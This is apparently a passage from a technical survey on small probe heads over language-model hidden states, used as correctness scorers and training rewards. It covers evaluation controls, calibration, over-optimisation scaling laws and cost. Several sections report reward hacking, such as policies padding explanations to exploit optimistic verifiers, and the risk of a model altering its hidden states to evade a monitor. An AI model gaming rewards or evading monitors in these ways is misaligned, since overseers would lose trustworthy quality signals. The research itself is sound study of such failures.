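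Suppose the hidden states also contain a real sign of correctness that is right 70% of the time in both datasets. Training on the first dataset would favour length, because it is right 85% of the time there, and the head would then fail on the second. Only comparing the head with length or testing it on the second dataset would expose the problem. Testing on new questions from the first dataset would not, because length also works on those questions. Shuffling the labels would not help either, because a head trained on shuffled labels would score about 50%, which would make the 85% look genuine.

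A fair test therefore needs several controls.

| Control | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Keep all responses to a question on the same side of the split | A head that has memorised questions or answers |
| Hold out a whole source, such as a dataset or a programming language | A cue that works in only one source |
| Score the same responses by length and other visible features | A head that does little more than measure those features |
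| Train a head on the answer without the question | A head that detects implausible answers |
| Train a head on the question without the answer | A head that detects hard questions |
| Use the model's own output probabilities as a score | A result that needs no hidden states |
| Retrain on shuffled labels | A head that fits noise, or a faulty test procedure |

### Length and other visible features

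On hard mathematics problems, simple features of a response's text predict correctness almost as well as a trained head does. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected 144,000 attempts at 35,854 problems from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained heads with 15 to 17 million weights to predict whether an attempt ends in the right answer. They compared these heads with a set of decision trees that used 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checks or retracts its work.

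On new problems, the head had a ROC-AUC of 0.81 with both models, while the text features reached 0.78 with the smaller model and 0.77 with the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to require a lead of 0.05, so the head failed their test. Adding the head's score to the text features raised the ROC-AUC by about 0.04, so the head does contain some information that the text features lack.

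They also measured the effect of a leaky split, in which 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with the training data. With Qwen3-8B, the ROC-AUC rose only from 0.809 to 0.817. But the difference in how often the Qwen3-4B head missed two kinds of failure grew from 3.7 to 8.5 points. A leak that barely changes the main figure can still distort a finding that depends on it, as one did more drastically in Kirin's first version.

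Despite a ROC-AUC of 0.81, the Qwen3-8B head missed many errors at a cut-off of 0.5. It passed about 80% of the wrong attempts at problems that the model seemed unable to solve, and 47% of the wrong attempts that the model could still have rescued at the end. About five in six attempts were right, so even a well-calibrated head gives few attempts a score below 0.5.

Finding the step at which an attempt fails was harder still. Subhnil and colleagues had the policy complete each wrong attempt several times from different steps, and defined the failing step as the first one after which its success rate stayed at or below 10%. Their length rule ignores the content and picks a step at a fixed fraction $f$ of the way through an attempt with $L$ steps:

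$$t = \mathrm{round}\big(f(L-1)\big).$$

With $f = 0.75$, the prediction for a 21-step attempt is step 15. The table shows the percentage of attempts on Qwen3-4B for which each method's prediction was within two steps of the failing step.

| Head's training target | Test attempts | Head | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing step | 2,289 | 46.3 | 46.9 |
| Failing step, second test set | 818 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
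| Success rate of completions | 205 to 242 per run | 34.0 to 36.4 | 48.1 |
| Final answer | 205 to 242 per run | 30.4 to 34.2 | 48.1 |
| Success rate or final answer, pooled test | 818 | 31.9 to 38.0 | 44.6 |

No single head beat the length rule in any run. In the pooled test, the head trained on success rates had an advantage because about two thirds of the attempts in each run were in its training data, but it still scored below the rule. On Qwen3-8B, Subhnil and colleagues tested only this type of head, which scored at most 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

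The hidden states may still show which step fails. An average of five heads beat the rule by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 5.0) with one training setup and by 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0) with another. The labels were noisy because each step's label came from 4 to 16 completions. In about half the attempts, an extraction error also caused the hidden state recorded for the final step to come from an earlier step. The target also differs from ReProbe's, because a step can contain a mistake that the policy later corrects. The result therefore does not contradict ReProbe's out-of-domain gains in finding wrong steps.

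Visible features of an answer can predict its correctness better than a trained head. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features of the answer's length, format and completeness predicted correctness with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the heads. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise without hidden states.

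### The model's own probabilities

To remove such features, Villuri and colleagues gave the model a set of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation. The arguments came from 30 proof structures, each written in 20 topics. The researchers trained each head on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, so the head could not succeed by recognising a structure from training.

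Qwen3-0.6B answered yes every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear head on its hidden states was right 89.8% of the time. Compared only with the model's answers, the head seems to have found information that those answers don't reflect.

Most of that knowledge was already in the output probabilities, however. The answer depends only on the sign of the margin

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{no}),$$

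and the margin was positive for every conclusion. But it was usually larger for valid ones. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one a margin of 2, the model says yes to both, but a threshold of 2.93, the average fitted value, separates them. Changing that single number raised accuracy to 81.0%. The table shows how the comparison changes with model size.

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
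|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one-word answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| ROC-AUC of margin | .887 | .979 | .980 |
| ROC-AUC of head | .964 | .989 | .989 |

The head's lead over the margin falls from 0.076 to about 0.01. The largest model's one-word answers look poor mainly because 113 of them contained neither yes nor no. Even at 0.6 billion parameters, the model's one-word accuracy is a much weaker baseline than its probabilities. A trained head has to beat those probabilities to show that using hidden states is worthwhile.

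### Implausible answers and hard questions

A head may also use only part of its input. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a head on Qwen3-0.6B could still tell valid conclusions from invalid ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises. With premises from another argument, it scored 0.828. Many edited conclusions evidently sound wrong by themselves. Without premises, negated conclusions were the easiest to spot, with a ROC-AUC of 0.933.

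When the edit only swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words, the result without premises fell to 0.592, but the full head still reached 0.915. So the head uses the premises when it can't score well without them. Shuffling the labels within each structure almost never produced a result as high as the real one (p ≤ 0.001).

In a second task, Villuri and colleagues removed plausibility as a cue. An ant follows moves on a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. No pair of coordinates sounds more plausible than another, and a head that was not given the moves scored exactly 0.500. With two or three moves, the full head scored 0.704 and the model's margin 0.587. With four to six moves, the scores fell to 0.581 and 0.538, probably because the model could not work out the position.

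The reverse problem is a head that detects hard questions and ignores the answers. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each programming problem. They labelled each program by running tests, then asked the model that wrote it whether it was correct. One linear head used the hidden state just before the model's yes or no answer, another used the state at the end of the code, and a third used the state before the model had written any code. The table gives their ROC-AUC on new problems. The last two columns compare only programs written for the same problem.

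| Model and hidden state | All programs | Same problem | Same problem, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before the yes or no | .886 | .553 | .540 |
| Qwen, end of the code | .895 | .620 | .627 |
| Qwen, before any code | .891 | .514 | .531 |
| gpt-oss, before the yes or no | .851 | .772 | .609 |
| gpt-oss, end of the code | .864 | .781 | .623 |
| gpt-oss, before any code | .720 | .524 | .478 |

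With Qwen, a head given no code did as well as the other two. High scores over all programs therefore mostly reflect which problems Qwen tends to fail. With gpt-oss, the heads distinguished good programs from bad ones for the same problem, but lost much of that ability in a new programming language.

Campos and colleagues conclude that these heads are better for deciding which problems need testing than for choosing among programs. Best-of-N results such as SWIFT's avoid this problem because they compare answers to the same question, but results that pool different questions need a head trained on the question alone as a baseline.

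### New datasets, languages and benchmarks

On new data, scores can still rank answers well but no longer be accurate as probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. These models often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. The researchers split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, mark each intermediate answer right or wrong. A small head then predicted the mark from the last layer's hidden state at that point. The selected head was linear in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

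In-domain accuracy ranged from 62% to 91%, but some of these figures look weaker when compared with giving every answer the same label. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the head correctly classified 80% of the intermediate answers on MATH, where labelling every answer correct would score about 70%. On AIME, the head was 85% accurate, but the published precision and recall imply that only about 12% of those answers were correct, so labelling every answer wrong would have scored about 88%.

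Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. If a head is calibrated, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between scores and actual success rates. Zhang and colleagues describe the in-domain error as below 0.1, but three of their 24 values are 0.13 or 0.14, and the rest are 0.10 or less.

The next table shows transfer between datasets for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the ROC-AUC first and the calibration error in brackets. KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic questions.

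| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | .82 (.05) | .80 (.08) | .69 (.25) | .56 (.10) |
| MATH | .83 (.04) | .84 (.03) | .76 (.28) | .63 (.08) |
| KnowLogic | .77 (.17) | .74 (.19) | .81 (.31) | .67 (.07) |

Heads trained on GSM8K transfer well to MATH, and vice versa. On AIME, the MATH head ranks answers nearly as well as a head trained on older AIME problems, which has a ROC-AUC of 0.80. However, the MATH head's calibration error is 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME head. One likely reason is that 77% of the answers in the MATH training data were correct, far more than on AIME, so the MATH head's scores are too high there. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so all its figures are uncertain.

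Poor calibration matters when a score triggers an action. On MATH, stopping once the head's score for an answer passed 0.85 cut the generated text by 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. On AIME, the same threshold would probably make the system stop at many wrong answers.

Transfer also varies between models. With QwQ-32B, a head trained on MATH had a ROC-AUC of only 0.55 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their heads with length or output probabilities. Question difficulty may explain part of the results, since the heads' accuracy on MATH was already within 14% of its peak a tenth of the way through the reasoning that led to an answer.

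Campos and colleagues did include output probabilities in their tests on new data. Their test across programming languages used one collection of problems in Python, C++ and Java, with different problems for training and testing. Their test across benchmarks moved between LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that call software libraries. The table gives the ROC-AUC for predicting whether a program is correct. The last column uses the probability the model gives to "yes", which needs no labels.

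| Model and test data | Head trained on same source | Head trained on other source | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, programming languages | .878 | .790 | .755 |
| Qwen, BigCodeBench | .688 | .656 | .650 |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | .844 | .697 | .815 |
| gpt-oss, programming languages | .859 | .693 | .691 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | .649 | .575 | .648 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | .793 | .690 | .721 |

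The head beats the model's own probability in all six rows when it is trained on data from the same source as the test data, though its lead is only .001 on BigCodeBench with gpt-oss. With training data from another source, it falls behind in three rows and has no significant lead in a new language with either model. Most of the head's advantage over the model's probability, which needs no training, comes from having labels from the right source.

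Heads that predict whether the model's yes-or-no answer is right would be useful for deciding when to run tests, but they transferred even less well between benchmarks. With gpt-oss, ROC-AUC fell from 0.829 on LiveCodeBench to 0.478 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than random guessing.

The most robust head for this task on Qwen was among the smallest. To build it, Campos and colleagues copied part of the hidden state from one program's evaluation into another's and searched for six directions along which the copy transferred the verdict. The resulting linear head has seven trained weights, not counting the directions. In a new language, its ROC-AUC was 0.728, against 0.668 for a head on the whole hidden state. Small size alone doesn't explain the gain, because heads on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61. With gpt-oss, the six-direction head did slightly worse than the head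 on the whole hidden state.

### Large reward models on new data

None of these four studies tests a trained, text-based reward model under the same shift, so they cannot show that heads are more fragile than large reward models. Large models also fail on unfamiliar data. The reward models in *JudgeBreak* failed on expert-annotated writing, and the first 27-billion-parameter Skywork model failed on RM-Bench's hard-style pairs.

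Two comparisons covered earlier tested both kinds of scorer on the same new data, with opposite results. ReProbe found wrong steps outside mathematics more accurately than the PRMs, but only ReProbe had been trained on solutions from the tested policy. In Li and colleagues' experiment with equal labels, the fully trained model still outperformed the head on new benchmarks.

For text reward models, the programming data of Campos and colleagues would allow a direct test. Researchers could train a head and a complete reward model on the same labelled Python programs, then score both on C++ and Java.

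## Small heads used as training rewards

A scorer can be accurate on fixed data and still fail as a training reward, because training moves the policy towards responses that the scorer overrates. SWIFT's best-of-N results do not test the effect of this shift, since they come from choosing among responses that the policy already writes. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 has a flaw that earns it a top score. A test set of 1,000 responses would probably contain no such response, but training could spread the flaw to most of the policy's output.

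A head that reads the policy has a second problem, because training changes the hidden states as well as the text. Let $r_\theta(y)$ be the head's score for response $y$ when the policy has weights $\theta$. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(y)\big].$$

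The first part of the gradient changes which responses the policy writes. The second changes the hidden states behind a given response, which can raise the score without changing the text. Standard policy-gradient methods use only the first part, so they don't optimize the hidden states directly, but every update still alters those states, and the head may no longer score them accurately. If the head reads a frozen copy of the model instead, the second part is zero because the score depends only on the text.

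Many current training methods compare several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. A head that mainly detects hard questions, as Campos and colleagues' heads did with Qwen, would score these responses similarly and so provide little training signal, even if its ROC-AUC over all questions were high.

### How size affects over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can optimise a policy against a reward model before true quality falls. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true or "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against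 each proxy.

They measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the further the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

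Setting the derivative of the second formula to zero puts the peak of reinforcement learning at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy reward model, while $\beta$ fell roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A larger proxy therefore allowed more training before quality fell, and quality reached a higher peak. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d$ = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the gold reward there from 1.4 to 1.8.

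This is evidence against reward models that are small in total, but much weaker evidence against small heads, which can use a large backbone. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out data would be equally robust, regardless of their size and number of labels. They found weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 selection. If the same were true of heads, held-out loss would matter more than the number of trained weights, but they tested only complete models.

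With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

KL divergence is a fair measure of optimisation only within one method, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold reward. The experiments also use a gold reward model in place of people, so they don't capture the error that arises when people's labels differ from what they want.

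### What later work adds

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

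Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a prompt. The reward model's parameter count does not appear. Once labels are the limiting factor, squaring their number raises the limit by only about 41%, and moving the policy further from its start adds nothing.

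The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$ at every proxy size, with $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. But for the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

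Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing responses and did not train a policy. Their derivation also assumes that comparing responses gives no information about any others. A head on a pretrained backbone can generalise to new responses, so the formula is not a strict limit for such heads. Still, it suggests that making a head small won't make up for a shortage of labels.

### When a verifier errs upwards

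Verifiers that make similar numbers of ranking errors can affect training differently. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task that has an exact answer. A rule-based gate allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. A program can check all 124,416 possible combinations and so compute the true reward of every explanation.

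A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained for 150 steps against the exact verifier and several flawed ones. Its true reward was .731 at the start. "Selection error" is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. A verifier is optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. Two values in the last column are from two training runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | Direction of error | Selection error | True reward after training |
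|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | .838, .905 |
| Checks that the cited features suffice for the decision | optimistic | .208 | .667, .639 |
| Checks only that no cause is missing | optimistic | .132 | .692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | pessimistic | .143 | .678, .648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | pessimistic | .308 | .641 |
| Language model extracts the cited features | pessimistic | .090 | .865 |

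The selection error for the language model comes from a different set of test explanations, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

Both optimistic verifiers ignored irrelevant citations, and the policy learned to add them. In one late example, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. In one run, the sufficiency verifier gave the trained policy .940 on held-out cases, while the policy's true reward had fallen to .667.

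The noisy verifiers did about as much damage in total. Optimistic verifiers did more damage than pessimistic ones only after adjusting for selection error and for the share of steps that changed the policy. The verifier that checked only for missing causes, for example, gave every response in a group the same score at half the steps, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. The adjusted damage was 2.3 times as high for optimistic verifiers (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). A replication with other software and models gave a ratio of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5), but the sufficiency verifier did much less damage there, between .017 and .096 instead of .218. The evidence therefore supports a difference between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers but does not establish its size.

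The damage from optimistic verifiers is also harder to notice, because the training score rose as the explanations got worse. With noisy verifiers, the training score fell along with the true reward.

Overrating every response by the same amount would do no harm, because subtracting the group's average cancels the error. A verifier is dangerous when it overrates something the policy can learn to do. The study tested no trained heads, so it does not show which way heads usually err. Subhnil and colleagues' head passed most wrong attempts at problems the model couldn't solve, but that alone does not show whether it would rank wrong attempts above right ones in a group.

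### Features as Rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used small heads to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own false statements. "Features" here means information a head can extract from hidden states.

The system has four heads. The first finds each checkable claim in a long answer, and the second estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability is at least 0.7, the policy has to maintain, correct or retract the claim. The third head scores corrections using hidden states from layer 20, and the fourth scores retractions using layers 20 and 30. Only the third and fourth heads contribute to the reward.

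Each reward head uses learned attention to decide which tokens matter, then predicts whether the change succeeded. The published code implies that almost all of its weights lie in two maps from Gemma's 3,840-number hidden states to 1,024 numbers:

$$2 \times 3{,}840 \times 1{,}024 \approx 7.9 \text{ million}.$$

That is close to the size of ReProbe and about 30 times the size of SWIFT.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable Google model, produced the labels using web search. It checked nearly 5 million claims in 76,849 answers and found 23% of the claims unsupported. It then graded about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or retract unsupported claims. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, while 69% of the retractions identified the right error.

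The reward also depends on a frozen copy of Gemma, prompted as a judge, which first checks whether the change is readable and specific. An unreadable change receives −0.2, and one that is vague or keeps the claim receives 0. A correction that passes the checks receives the head's estimated probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retractions are easier, so Prasad and colleagues multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65 and adjusted it during training to aim for a 60:40 ratio of corrections to retractions.

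The next table compares the number of false claims per answer, averaged over three runs. The count excludes false claims that the policy corrected or retracted, and includes true claims that it wrongly changed.

| Setup | False claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Original model, with its corrections inserted as it writes | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
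| Trained model, with corrections inserted | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing each correction from 32 candidates | 7.4 | 58% |

Prasad and colleagues report the 58% reduction as their main result and divide it into three parts. Training made the policy's ordinary answers more accurate (10 points), inserted corrections made the rest of the answer more accurate (35 points), and the corrections and retractions resolved false claims directly (13 points). But the original model achieved a 31% reduction with the first two heads and inserted corrections, so reinforcement learning accounts for a little under half of the total.

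The effect on the rewarded skill was larger. Before training, the policy successfully corrected or retracted 21% of the false claims that the heads detected, without choosing among candidates. After training, it did so for 56%. Gemini, not the heads, assessed the corrections and retractions, so the policy did more than raise its own reward. However, the heads had learned from Gemini's labels, so any consistent errors by Gemini would affect both the training and the test. Prasad and colleagues checked samples of the labels by hand.

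Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with the small heads cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, about 90 times as much. The lower figure excludes the cost of the millions of Gemini labels needed to build the heads.

They also compared the heads with a much cheaper judge, Gemma itself, prompted to rate changes on a scale of 1 to 10. The heads did nearly 15 points better at choosing among 256 candidates from the untrained model. This comparison only tests selection, so it does not show how well a policy trained on Gemma's ratings would perform.

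### The frozen copy and the checks for gaming

During training, the heads read a frozen copy of Gemma that processed the policy's text, so the policy could raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing its own hidden states. Prasad and colleagues chose this design because a model trained against a monitor may learn to evade it. The design requires a pass through a second 12-billion-parameter model for every score. The heads still save a great deal compared with Gemini and web search, but much less compared with a conventional reward model of Gemma's size.

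After training, Prasad and colleagues used the heads to choose among 32 candidates, this time giving them hidden states from the trained policy instead of the frozen copy. The success rates were almost the same. Training had evidently not changed the hidden states enough to make the heads' rankings much worse, so a deployed system needs only one copy of the model. This does not show that using the policy's hidden states during training would have been safe.

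The policy's answers were also checked for unwanted changes. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not reduced its errors by making fewer claims. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, but accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer break down.

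The full results also show that training made the model worse at keeping true claims that the second head wrongly flags, about one per answer. The original model kept these claims 29% to 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The reward encourages this because keeping a claim earns nothing, while any readable and specific change earns something, and the reward heads had trained only on changes to false claims. Like the optimistic verifiers, this reward overrates a behaviour that the policy can easily learn, here changing whatever the system flags. The 58% reduction already accounts for the resulting errors, but a less precise detector would lead to more of them.

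Prasad and colleagues say that the policy might still learn to exploit the heads with more training. Their longest run had 360 steps, and the success rate for corrections was still rising when it ended.

### R2M and the live policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present R2M, a method that feeds the current policy's last-layer hidden states into a reward model throughout training so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes. In the chat experiments, the reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

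The reward model first turns a response into a vector $H$. An attention module uses $H$ to extract information from the policy's hidden states, which gives a second vector $\hat H$. The head then scores a mixture of the two,

$$H_{\text{final}} = \omega(t)\,H + (1-\omega(t))\,\hat H,$$

where the weight $\omega(t)$ starts at 1 and falls during training. The backbone of the reward model stays frozen. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the attention module has about 34 million weights, so R2M is light to update but not small in total.

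R2M uses no new human labels. At each step, it treats the responses it scores highest and lowest for a prompt as the chosen and rejected ones, then updates the attention module and the head. The next table gives win rates in per cent with RLOO, one of the two reinforcement learning methods tested. The chat figures are corrected for length.

| Reward during training | Llama 3 8B, chat | Qwen2.5-3B, chat | Pythia-2.8B, summaries |
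|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 28.4 | 21.9 | 75.3 |
| Policy's states added, nothing updated | 24.4 | 15.8 | 50.6 |
| Reward model trained further beforehand | 30.5 | 22.8 | 67.3 |
| Head alone updated | 31.0 | 23.2 | 66.9 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 24.8 | 81.6 |

Huang and colleagues describe the gains from updating only the head as limited. On chat, win rates rose by 2.6 and 1.3 points. The benchmark has 805 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so either gain could be due to chance. On summaries, updating the head made the policy 8.4 points worse than leaving the reward model unchanged.

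The cause may be the training signal rather than the head's size. When only the head changes, it learns from verdicts that the same reward model has just produced, so it gets no new information. R2M also learns from its own verdicts, but those are based partly on the policy's states. Replacing these states with random noise lowered Llama's chat win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the states seem to help.

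Fresh labels might help a small head more. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing training over a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds

$$\beta d \log k$$

to the gold reward, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and distances add up. Each stage would need new labels for the policy's latest responses.

Huang and colleagues conclude that R2M lets the policy move further from its starting point without over-optimisation. The higher win rates support this for the amount of training they used, but do not show where quality would peak if training continued.

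### A comparison at equal optimisation

None of these studies trains the same policy against both a small head and a large reward model with the same amount of optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied the size of complete models. Prasad and colleagues compared costs with Gemini but did not train a policy on a conventional reward model. R2M combines its small trained part with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

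A direct test would train a full reward model and a small head on a frozen backbone, using the same labels for both, then optimise the same starting policy against each with the same algorithm. It would compare an independent measure of quality at equal KL divergence from the starting policy rather than after equal numbers of steps, because one reward may move the policy faster than the other. Each run would need to continue until that measure had peaked. A third run, in which the head takes activations from the policy being trained, would show how much protection the frozen backbone provides.

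Prasad and colleagues argue that a simple head on pretrained features has fewer ways to fit the labels wrongly, which could leave the policy less to exploit. But Gao and colleagues found that their smallest proxy reward models were the easiest to over-optimise, and a small head may share this weakness if having few trained weights makes it behave like a small reward model.

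## The cost of oversight when everything is counted

A small head makes scoring nearly free in computation, but computation is only one of the costs of checking a model's output. People or programs have to supply labels, engineers have to refit the head when the policy changes, and someone has to deal with the errors it misses and the good responses it flags. For a system that scores $n$ responses before the developer replaces the policy, the average cost per response is

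$$C = T(c_1 + e\,c_2) + \frac{F}{n} + \pi m D + (1-\pi)\,aB + qH.$$

The first term is the cost of computation. $T$ is the number of tokens, $c_1$ is the cost per token of the scorer that checks every response, and $e$ is the share of responses sent on to a larger scorer with cost $c_2$. $F$ is the fixed cost of labels, storage and training. A share $\pi$ of responses are bad, the system misses a share $m$ of these, and each miss does harm $D$. The system wrongly flags a share $a$ of the good responses, at a loss of $B$ each. People review a share $q$ of all responses, at a cost of $H$ each. A smaller head directly lowers only $c_1$.

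### Computation per token

A linear head needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, so SWIFT's head on Llama-3.1-8B needs about 540,000 operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about 16 billion, nearly 30,000 times as many. But the policy also needs about 16 billion operations to write each token. If the policy has $N_P$ parameters and the reward model $N_R$, replacing the reward model with a head on the policy saves a share

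$$\frac{N_R}{N_P+N_R}$$

of the combined computation.

| Policy | Reward model replaced | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 50% |
| 8 billion | 70 billion | 90% |
| 70 billion | 8 billion | 10% |
| 8 billion | 400 million | 5% |

Replacing a reward model with a small head saves at most half of the total unless the reward model is larger than the policy. The saving also depends on how large a model the head can replace. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that linear heads detected attempts to get round a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier with 2% of the policy's parameters. Replacing a classifier that small saves only about 2% of the total.

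A retrained copy of the policy's final layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the policy's size. On Llama-3.1-8B, an extra copy of one layer would add about 440 million operations per token, which is less than 3% of the compute needed for generation, compared with 25% for the separate classifier.

A reward model usually accounts for a smaller share of running time than of operations, because it can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the policy generates them one at a time. ReProbe, for example, was less than 3 times as fast as the quickest process reward models.

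The saving in computation disappears if another model wrote the text, because running the backbone on that text takes 16 billion operations per token, the same as running a reward model of the backbone's size.

### Storing hidden states

At 16-bit precision, each number takes 2 bytes, so the hidden states that SWIFT uses take 33 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 270 kilobytes per token. Guo and colleagues trained each head on 48,000 responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The table shows the storage needed if every response had the maximum length.

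| Stored for training | Size |
|---|---|
| All 33 vectors for every token | 13.3 terabytes |
| Four layers for every token | 1.6 terabytes |
| One layer for every token | 0.4 terabytes |
| One average of all 33 vectors per response | 13 gigabytes |

The last row is enough for SWIFT without its gate, but training the gate requires the states of every token.

A team can also store only the text and recompute the hidden states on each training pass. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recommends storing the states on disk for heads that use a single layer, because this makes it faster to try new designs. It notes that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recommends recomputing them, and attributes the difference to the Anthropic heads' use of all layers.

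Activations from a long input take up a lot of space, even if only one layer is stored. For a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a million-token prompt takes about 8 gigabytes per layer. Kramár and colleagues found that including such prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

A deployed head doesn't need this storage, because it can update its score after each token and discard the hidden states. Kramár and colleagues derive the update for heads that use attention to weight tokens. If token $t$ has weight $w_t$ and value $v_t$, the weighted average $A_t$ follows

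$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \frac{w_t}{W_t}\,(v_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + w_t.$$

SWIFT's score has the same form, with gates as weights and token rewards as values. For rewards of 2, −1 and −6 and gates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the running score is 2, then 0.5, then −4.7. The last value is the same as the average computed at the end. The system only has to store $A_t$ and $W_t$.

However, the head should run on the same processor as the policy. Otherwise, a server that generates 50,000 tokens per second across all its users would have to move 13.5 gigabytes of hidden states every second.

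### Labels and new policies

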